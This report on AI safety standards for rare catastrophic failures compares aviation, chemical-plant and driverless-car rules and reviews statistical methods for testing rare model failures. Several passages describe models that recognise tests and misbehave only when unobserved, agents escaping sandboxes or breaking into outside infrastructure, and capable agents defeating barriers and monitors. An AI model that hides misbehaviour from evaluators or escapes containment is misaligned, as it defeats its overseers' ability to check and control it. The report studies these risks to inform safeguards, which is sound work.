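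The FAA exempts some equipment, such as evacuation slides and emergency lights, from its probability rules. This equipment matters only in an evacuation, and evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probability of a failure's effects. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. This is a useful precedent for AI because the FAA still set requirements where it could not calculate the probability.

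### The Boeing 737 MAX

The strictest aviation rules apply to a failure only if the manufacturer classifies it correctly. Boeing rated the severity of one failure on the 737 MAX too low, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

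Boeing rated the effect of MCAS activating by mistake as "major". According to KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, this rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the effects of each component's failure, which could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. The rating also allowed Boeing to use a single sensor. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance that Boeing followed, already included the principle that a single failure should not prevent a safe landing, but Boeing did not think this failure would prevent one.

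The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could set MCAS off. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, points out that a false sensor reading also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The simulator test was therefore a much simpler emergency than the one pilots faced in the air.

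On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew lost control and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew turned off the stabiliser's electric control, as the procedure required, but turned it back on while struggling to keep the nose up.

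On the aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault, turned off the electric control and landed safely. This gives some support to Boeing's view that trained pilots could cope, but only one of the three crews that faced the fault succeeded, far below the reliability Boeing had assumed. The FAA (2022) later found that MCAS's repeated activation contributed most to the crews' excessive workload. Boeing redesigned the software to compare both sensors and to act only once per event.

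Boeing had also calculated that a false reading from one sensor combined with the loss of the other was beyond extremely improbable. The calculation treated the two faults as independent and, even if correct, was irrelevant to MCAS, which a single false reading could activate.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the problem in modern aircraft accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, has always been safety requirements that did not cover the hazard, not a failure to check that the system met its specification. They expect writing adequate requirements to be especially hard for general-purpose AI models, because developers do not know where people will use them. They add that a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. If an AI standard required stricter tests for more severe failures, someone other than the developer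 would need to check the severity ratings.

### The worst release from a chemical plant

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Six years later Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate the risk of similar accidents in the United States. The EPA's Risk Management Program covers plants that hold more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable chemicals.

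An operator must analyse a worst-case release regardless of how likely it is. For a toxic gas, it assumes that the largest vessel loses all its contents in ten minutes, in calm weather that disperses the gas slowly. A tank with 90 tons of chlorine would therefore release nine tons a minute. The operator then calculates how far a dangerous concentration would spread and estimates how many people live within that distance. It may count on a passive barrier that would survive the accident, such as a wall around the tank, but not on alarms, automatic valves or anything else that has to activate.

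Most plants must also analyse a more likely release, such as a leak from a broken hose, and in that analysis they may count on active safeguards. If the gas would reach ten miles in the worst case and one mile in the likelier one, the worst-case area is 100 times as large. A fire service that planned only for the worst case might evacuate a city when only people in a few streets needed to leave, but it would be unprepared for the disaster if it planned only for the likelier release.

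The EPA's worst-case rule requires operators to analyse a worst-case release and disclose the results. It does not require them to build a tank that cannot fail, or to show that the neighbours would survive if it did. Other provisions require accident prevention, and the Clean Air Act imposes a general duty to design and maintain a safe facility, but none of them requires operators to design for the worst-case release.

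The analysis can still affect what a plant has to do. A plant generally faces lighter requirements if nobody lives or works off-site within reach of the worst-case release and it has had no accident with serious off-site effects in the past five years. The operator qualifies by showing that the consequences would be limited, so it does not need to estimate how likely the release is.

A worst-case analysis also covers causes whose likelihood nobody can estimate, because it considers the same gas release whether a saboteur or a corroded weld broke the tank. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington quickly replaced its chlorine gas with a safer form of bleach, which reduced the harm an attack could do without anyone having to predict one. However, Congress restricted online publication of worst-case results in 1999 out of concern that terrorists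 could use them to choose targets, although people can still read them in federal reading rooms.

Even this rule excludes some catastrophes. It covers one vessel or process at a time, so an earthquake that broke several tanks could be worse than the "worst case". It also applies only to listed chemicals. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company had filed a risk management plan for ammonia, but the chemical that exploded was ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list.

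An AI developer could carry out a similar analysis, but the worst case would be harder to define because nobody knows the most harm a capable model could do. A tank, by comparison, can release no more gas than it holds. The developer could set a limit by restricting the model's access. An agent that can reach only ten test computers and cannot copy itself elsewhere has a much smaller worst case than one with administrator passwords and an internet connection. But this limit depends on containment, so the developer would also have to consider what happens if containment fails.

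### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it without the driver's constant attention. It originally allowed automated driving up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Manufacturers must meet the regulation to get these systems approved in countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The United States does not use UN vehicle regulations.

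The regulation's main safety requirement is that the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This wording would be hard to test on its own, so the regulation defines several situations precisely. One is a slower car cutting in from another lane. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, meaning the time until the cars would touch at their current speeds, satisfies this condition when the other car enters the lane:

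time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first part of the formula is the time to collision needed by a car that brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking. The other 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take full effect. If the automated car is 60 km/h faster than the other car:

- Relative speed: 60 km/h = 16.7 metres per second
- Minimum time to collision: 16.7 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 1.74 seconds
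- Minimum distance: 16.7 × 1.74 = 29 metres

If the other car cuts in 35 metres ahead, the system must avoid the collision, provided the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If it cuts in 20 metres ahead, a collision does not necessarily break the rule, but the system must still try to reduce the impact.

The formula leaves out probability, so a cut-in at 30 metres counts even if it almost never happens, and one at 20 metres is excluded even if drivers do it every day. The regulation also requires the system to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, although it was written for roads closed to pedestrians. The drafters included this rare event because a car can prevent the collision and an inspector can stage a test with a dummy.

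Limiting a standard to "preventable" accidents excludes some severe ones, and it can weaken the standard if regulators judge preventability by what current products can do. A collision that is unavoidable with today's sensors may be avoidable with better ones, or at a lower speed. Similarly, an AI developer might argue that it could not have prevented a model's behaviour after release, even though it could have prevented the harm by not releasing the model.

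### Hazards that nobody has listed

A car can cause an accident even if every part works as intended. For example, its camera might mistake a white lorry for bright sky. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings "safety of the intended functionality". In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast it with traditional safety engineering, which looked for failures and assumed that a system was safe if it worked as intended. They think frontier AI frameworks mostly address safety of the intended functionality, because these frameworks focus on what a model can do.

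ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, applies this idea to road vehicles. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer reduces known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting where it can drive. The developer also searches for unknown hazards through simulation, varied road tests and monitoring after release, and has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

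A developer that follows ISO 21448 has to keep looking for new hazards after it has tested every scenario on its list. If a long search finds nothing new, few hazards may remain, or the developer may have looked in the wrong places. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Newer driving rules combine these approaches. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles use the foreseeable-and-preventable test and suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft global regulation covering a much wider range of automated driving systems, and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a planned June vote. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to present a safety case, pass an audit of how it manages safety, and monitor its vehicles in use. This would reduce reliance on a fixed list of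 tests, since a safety case can cover scenarios that regulators did not describe.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about six metres before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

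Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a stationary car can cause another crash. The software did not recognise that this collision was different. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers concluded that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and checked before driving on.

An investigator could reasonably blame the other driver for the first impact, but the dragging was a separate event that Cruise's taxi could have prevented by staying where it was. Regulation 157, which did not apply in San Francisco, requires a car to stop after a collision it can detect. The taxi had already stopped once before it dragged the woman, so a safety analysis that ended at the first stop would have missed the dragging.

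On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging. The company's lawyers later found that staff had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle regulator, found that the company had left the dragging out of crash reports.

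Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change their software so they would stay stopped after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would have anywhere from one such collision every two or three years to about four a year.

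At an average of 20 miles per hour, Cruise's estimate corresponds to one collision every 500,000 to 5 million hours. The FAA's limit for failures that seriously injure or kill a few people is about one in 10 million hours, so the taxi's failure was two to 20 times too frequent by that standard. It was still rare enough that Cruise could have driven millions of test miles without seeing it. An engineer could have found it more easily by asking what the car should do if a person were underneath it.

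### What each rule catches and misses

Each approach would leave a different gap in an AI standard:

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's probability limit | Severe failures that are not rare enough | Failures in too low a severity class, or with a wrong estimate | Few defensible probabilities |
| Aviation's single-failure rule | Catastrophes that depend on one part, however reliable | Combinations that engineers wrongly treat as independent | Safeguards may share a weakness |
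| Worst-case release analysis | Severe accidents from any cause, including sabotage | Unlisted chemicals and accidents involving several vessels | No natural maximum for the harm |
| Foreseeable and preventable collisions | Rare events that engineers can describe and stage | Unforeseen events and those judged unavoidable | Far more possible situations than on a road |

The chemical rule could have corrected Boeing's mistake. It does not count safeguards that have to activate, and a pilot who must respond within seconds is such a safeguard. If Boeing had assumed the pilots would not respond when it rated the failure, the worst case would have been the loss of the aircraft, and the rating would have been catastrophic. The FAA's rules would then have barred a design in which a single sensor could cause the failure.

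An AI regulator could use the same order. It could require developers to rate the severity of a failure before counting the protection from filters, monitors or human supervisors, and then to show that the failure of any one safeguard would not lead to a catastrophe. But most frontier models might fall into the highest class, because someone can describe a disastrous use for almost any capable model. The regulator would then need another way to decide which of these disasters justify expensive safeguards. The FAA uses probability, which its engineers can estimate from decades of failure records.

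## Can a very rare AI failure be tested for?

Testing can show that a failure is rare if the failure is easy to recognise and each trial takes few resources. Showing that a catastrophe is as rare as aviation rules require would take more trials than anyone can run. Newer statistical methods reduce the number needed, but not by enough. Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

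### Three million clean trials

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before that record becomes surprising, which by convention means a chance below 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
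- For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures, or 4.7 million with one.

A failure rate of one in a million means an average of 1,000 failures in a billion uses. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses will produce fewer than one failure on average, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, three times the number of uses the test was meant to cover.

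Three million trials are affordable for some failures. They cost $30,000 if each is a conversation that costs one cent to run and grade, but $30 million if each is a task that takes an AI agent hours and costs $10. Grading also becomes a problem at this scale, because another program usually has to do it. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, and people would have to separate these from about three real failures. A grader that misses failures is worse, because failures may have occurred even if none were recorded.

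A safety standard could at least require developers to report how many trials they ran. If a developer finds no failures in 500 trials, the failure rate is probably below 0.6%, which would still allow up to six million failures in a billion uses.

### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers reached this limit long before language models existed. In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli published a paper arguing that it is infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also considered systems that run several separately written programs as backups for one another, and concluded that experiments could not establish that the programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

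Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If software has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, its chance of surviving another t hours is only about 50%. More generally, its chance of surviving a further s hours is roughly t ÷ (t + s). By this formula, a developer that has run one million test conversations without a failure has about a 0.1% chance of serving a billion real ones without a failure.

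That figure is pessimistic because it assumes the developer knows nothing else about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that aircraft engineers support claims of fewer than one failure in a billion demands with a near-complete understanding of the system as well as testing. They consider this understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, because the system's behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque. An AI developer therefore must rely more on testing than an aircraft manufacturer does, although the tests are no more powerful.

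Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars in 2016. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The company would almost certainly change its software in that time, so the early miles would be evidence about an older version.

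### Why the assumptions fail for AI models

The rule of three works only if the tester samples from the conditions of actual use and those conditions stay the same. Neither is true for a general-purpose model.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated that it would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, one version had an estimated 19% chance of a harmful answer. A tester who asked the original question 10,000 times would have had a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Repeating one prompt, even a million times, is therefore a poor test of the model as a whole.

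*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that no finite set of tests can cover all possible prompts, whose number is effectively unlimited. The mix of prompts also changes. If an attacker publishes a wording that works, a prompt that almost nobody used last week may become common. A long record without failures may belong to an older model that customers no longer use. Agents can also influence one another, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face, and one failure then makes the next more likely.

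### Making the rare failure common

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making the failure more frequent and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries. A tester builds an altered copy that gives the same harmful answers 10,000 times as often, or once in ten tries. In 1,000 tries the copy produces about 100 harmful answers, and the tester counts each as one ten-thousandth of a failure:

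- 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 failures in 1,000 tries
- 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

Plain sampling would need about 10 million tries to produce 100 harmful answers. A tester can instead sample from a copy of the model that is more likely to give such answers, then correct for the difference. The correction is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so the tester can calculate how much more likely each answer was from the copy than from the original.

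Angell and colleagues built such copies by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal calculations that makes it less likely to refuse. They first showed why the method is needed. They put 313 harmful questions to five models that had received safety training, without any trick to get round it, and compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in one try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 tries |
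|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who looked at one answer per question would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas plain sampling with 500 answers would find no failures 95% of the time.

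These models are small and were tested on single requests rather than long tasks. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, but the 10,000 plain samples used as a check can't confirm anything that rare. The estimates around 1 in 10,000 are much better supported than the lowest ones.

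The method can be very precise when failures are easy to recognise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a version of it to school mathematics problems, where a small group of inputs causes a disproportionate share of the mistakes. It estimates error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. At the lower rate, plain sampling would need about 100 million problems for the same precision. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an agent's plan would end in disaster.

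### What happens at one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well such methods work on much rarer events. They used three tiny models and eight kinds of random text, and asked how often a model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular unlikely token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each kind of text. They then gave each method only about 65,000 runs to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

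Importance sampling did best. Its main competitor, activation extrapolation, fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often they would reach the values that produce the rare token. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it does not search for inputs that cause the failure, so it could work where nobody can find one.

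Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, because its search had found no input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton had corrected for such zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, although its errors varied more from token to token.

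The best method in the comparison depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. A regulator would also have to choose this penalty. For a catastrophe, a method that overestimates the risk seems preferable, because a false alarm leads to unnecessary work while an estimate of zero may lead to no work at all. These results come from tiny models producing one token, whereas a catastrophe would involve thousands of tokens and the outside world.

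### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Other methods approach the failure gradually. A tester runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the worst responses, and creates variations of them that produce responses at least as bad. The tester then keeps the worst 10% of the new set and repeats the process. After six rounds, the remaining prompts represent (1/10)^6, or one in a million, of the original population, and the tester has run thousands of trials instead of millions.

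In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this approach on ten open models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often a model produces an extremely long response, which wastes computing power, and needed as few as 200 trials. Their method requires no access to a model's internals, so an outside auditor could use it. However, they drew the prompts from a mathematically constructed population, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the failure happens in real use.

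The approach also needs a measure of how close each response came to failing. For runaway responses, the tester can use length, since a response of 5,000 words is closer to failure than one of 500. Some dangerous failures may give no such warning. If a model behaves perfectly until it sees one particular date, every earlier response looks equally safe, and the tester can't tell which prompts to keep.

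Aircraft engineers have a related technique called adaptive stress testing. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as a pilot's slow reaction, and searches for the most likely sequence that ends in a near miss. The search gives engineers a specific failure to fix, but not the overall probability of failure. The method depends on a simulator that assigns believable probabilities to each disturbance. Engineers can build one for two aircraft on crossing paths, but not yet for everything that people might ask an AI agent to do.

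### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has not yet produced one. They measure this chance for each query in a test set, then use the ten highest values to project the highest chance in a larger set.

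The projection follows a regular pattern. If the worst chance is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a chance of 10^−6 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, so the forecast shrinks it by another sixth at each step:

| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the worst query |
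|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 1 in 47 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

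A forecast with an error that large can still be useful here, though it would be unacceptable in designing a bridge. If a developer sees no failures in 1,000 tests but forecasts a 1 in 3,000 chance of failure for the worst query in wider use, it has a reason to strengthen its safeguards even if the true chance is 1 in 300 or 1 in 30,000.

The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think this would require only slightly more extrapolation, but generating enough queries to check would be prohibitively expensive. They also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and an attacker has an incentive to send ones that don't.

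Later research has improved parts of the method. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took too much computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to make that broader estimate, then used about 2,300 reworded queries to predict the worst risk among about 5,400 others. Their measure is more realistic, but their forecast extrapolates much less far. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes training the model itself so that a fixed forecasting method predicts its highest risk scores more accurately. If this works on frontier models, a standard could require developers to make their models' failures predictable as well as rare.

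### How often, and whether at all

The methods above estimate how often a failure occurs. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a failure, tests whether it can occur at all. A red team that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen has shown that the safeguard can fail, but not how often ordinary users would get the same answer, because the testers deliberately chose unusual prompts.

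When a red team finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose 300 testers each spend a week trying to defeat a safeguard, and all fail. By the rule of three, fewer than 1% of similar people would probably succeed in a week. But this estimate doesn't apply to an attacker with more skill, more time or a better model to help. Bloomfield and Rushby call red-teaming a weak form of assurance, and criticise AI safety frameworks for relying on it.

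How to test for a rare failure depends on whether someone is trying to cause it. Someone who wants a biological weapon will choose his own prompts, so a failure matters even if ordinary users never see it. He can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of success. A standard for misuse should therefore require red-teaming and measure the chance of success over a whole campaign rather than in a single attempt. For a model that sorts emergency calls, nobody is trying to cause the failure, so a regulator needs to know how often it happens in normal use.

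*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how a new model would behave in normal use. The new model writes the next response in real conversations with an earlier model, after identifying details have been removed. Reviewers can then estimate how often it would misbehave with customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in 92% of cases the method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

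Predicting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues found that their method was more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content. Overall, it did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. That assumption works well when little changes between models, but a developer relying on it would have no warning that a new model was much worse. The simulation is therefore most useful for detecting, before release, that a new model misbehaves more often.

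The rule of three still limits the method, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests. A regulator would also have trouble checking the results because real conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't see this evidence. A standard that required estimates of failure in normal use would also have to give an independent body secure access to the data or accept the developer's figures.

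### Models that recognise a test

A clean test record is weak evidence of safety if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell when they are being tested, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Frontier models have become far more capable since then, so today's models would probably score higher.

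A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would with a customer, or it may behave well only because it believes it is being tested. More trials can't show which. Suppose that out of 100 models, 80 are safe, ten misbehave openly and ten misbehave only when they believe nobody is testing them. A thorough test removes the ten that misbehave openly. Ten of the 90 that pass are still dangerous, so the share of models that hide their misbehaviour rises from 10% to 11%, and running the test a million more times would not change it.

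*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* goes further and suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. In this example, a pass is very weak evidence of deception and much stronger evidence against open misbehaviour. A regulator should still value the test, but also look for other evidence about hidden misbehaviour.

A simulation that continues real conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario does. However, a test for catastrophe usually has to offer the model an extraordinary opportunity, such as a chance to copy itself to another computer, and such opportunities rarely arise in ordinary conversations. Believable scenarios may therefore be harder to create for more serious failures.

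Wu and Hilton suggest defining a population of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might see after release, and estimating the probability of a catastrophic response across all of it. With activation extrapolation, the tester would not need to find the particular input that makes the model misbehave, so it would matter less whether the model could recognise a staged test. This is the strongest reason to continue research on the method even though it performed worse than importance sampling, but nobody can yet rely on it for a frontier model.

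### Catastrophes that nobody can stage or has imagined

Testers can't release a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work, so they have to measure something earlier and less harmful and assume that it is related to the catastrophe. Jones and colleagues, for example, measured the chance that a model would mention bleach as an ingredient of chlorine gas. They studied power-seeking with multiple-choice questions, and acknowledge that a model's answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. A tester can estimate very precisely how often such a substitute occurs and still know little about the catastrophe, because the connection between the two is uncertain.

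Every method in this section also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a failure, but accidents often come from combinations that nobody thought to define. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many of the worst accidents, including Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, involved unexpected interactions between components that were working as specified. Testing each component separately, however many times, would not have revealed those interactions.

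Testers can at least estimate what share of future failures will be of a kind they have not yet seen. Alan Turing devised a method for a similar problem, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. By this method, if testers have recorded 200 failures, and 20 of those are each the only one of their kind, then about 20/200, or 10%, of future failures will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't measure how severe the new failures will be. But a developer whose testers keep finding new kinds of failure has a less complete list than one whose testers keep finding the same few.

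Real use will reveal some of the failures that testing misses. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argues that developers should keep gathering evidence after release through monitoring and incident reports. This works well for failures that begin with small, recoverable incidents, but if the first occurrence is the catastrophe, monitoring will detect it too late.

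## What evidence can stand in for a direct test?

When nobody can run enough trials to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe, a regulator can ask a developer to estimate it from smaller failures, write an argument that its system is safe, submit to an outside audit, or run emergency drills. For AI, the estimates are weak because they depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. Drills are the most promising substitute because a developer can repeat them often without knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

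### From a first event to a catastrophe

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind WASH-1400, divides an accident into steps that happen more often than the accident itself. Suppose a developer wants to know how often an AI agent will escape from a test environment and reach outside computers. With invented numbers, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. **Choose an initiating event.** This is whatever starts the accident. Here, an agent tries to get out, which happens ten times a year.
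2. **Draw an event tree.** The tree branches at each safeguard. A network barrier holds or fails. If it fails, the monitoring system stops the run in time or does not. Only the path on which both fail ends in an escape.
3. **Draw a fault tree for each safeguard.** This tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Monitoring fails if no alarm goes off (1 in 200). It also fails if the person on duty responds too late (1 in 20) and the automatic shutdown does not work (1 in 10). The total is 1/200 + (1/20 × 1/10), or 1 in 100.
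4. **Combine the numbers.** If the barrier also fails once in 100 attempts, the agent escapes 10 × 1/100 × 1/100 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.
5. **Add the uncertainty.** The analyst replaces each number with a range and recalculates many times, which gives a range for the final answer.

### When one cause disables two safeguards

The fourth step assumed that the barrier and the monitoring fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a server they both use:

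- Both fail from the shared cause: 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000
- Both fail separately in the same attempt: (9/10 × 1/100)² = about 1 in 12,300
- Total: about 1 in 925

The agent now escapes about once in 93 years instead of once in 1,000, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine in ten escapes. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, reducing the chance of total failure only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000. If all the safeguards failed independently, adding a third would reduce that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

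Shared causes dominate rare accidents for this reason. Each new safeguard makes a coincidence of separate failures much less likely, but it does nothing about a cause that disables all of them. The result therefore depends heavily on the share of failures with a common cause, which is often the number that analysts know least about:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both safeguards fail | Average time between escapes |
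|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | 500 years |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 | 93 years |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | 20 years |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited flaws in shared research infrastructure, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI could do this without knowing what share of failures those services would have caused.

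The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, for controls both individually and in combination. A regulator could check such an estimate by asking for a list of every server, password and model that two safeguards have in common. Without that list, an analyst who wants to reach a target can easily lower the assumed fraction of failures that affect both safeguards from 10% to 1%, which makes the system look more than five times safer although nobody has changed it.

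### Adapting the method to AI

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators and transmission lines. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not work for a modern AI model. A neural network does not divide easily into parts with separate failure rates, and the model may fail in ways that the analysis does not include. The paper compares the task to analysing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

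This also affects the safeguards in the example. A figure of 1 in 100 makes sense if the barrier fails at random. But if the barrier has a flaw that a capable agent can find, the agent may get through every time after it first succeeds.

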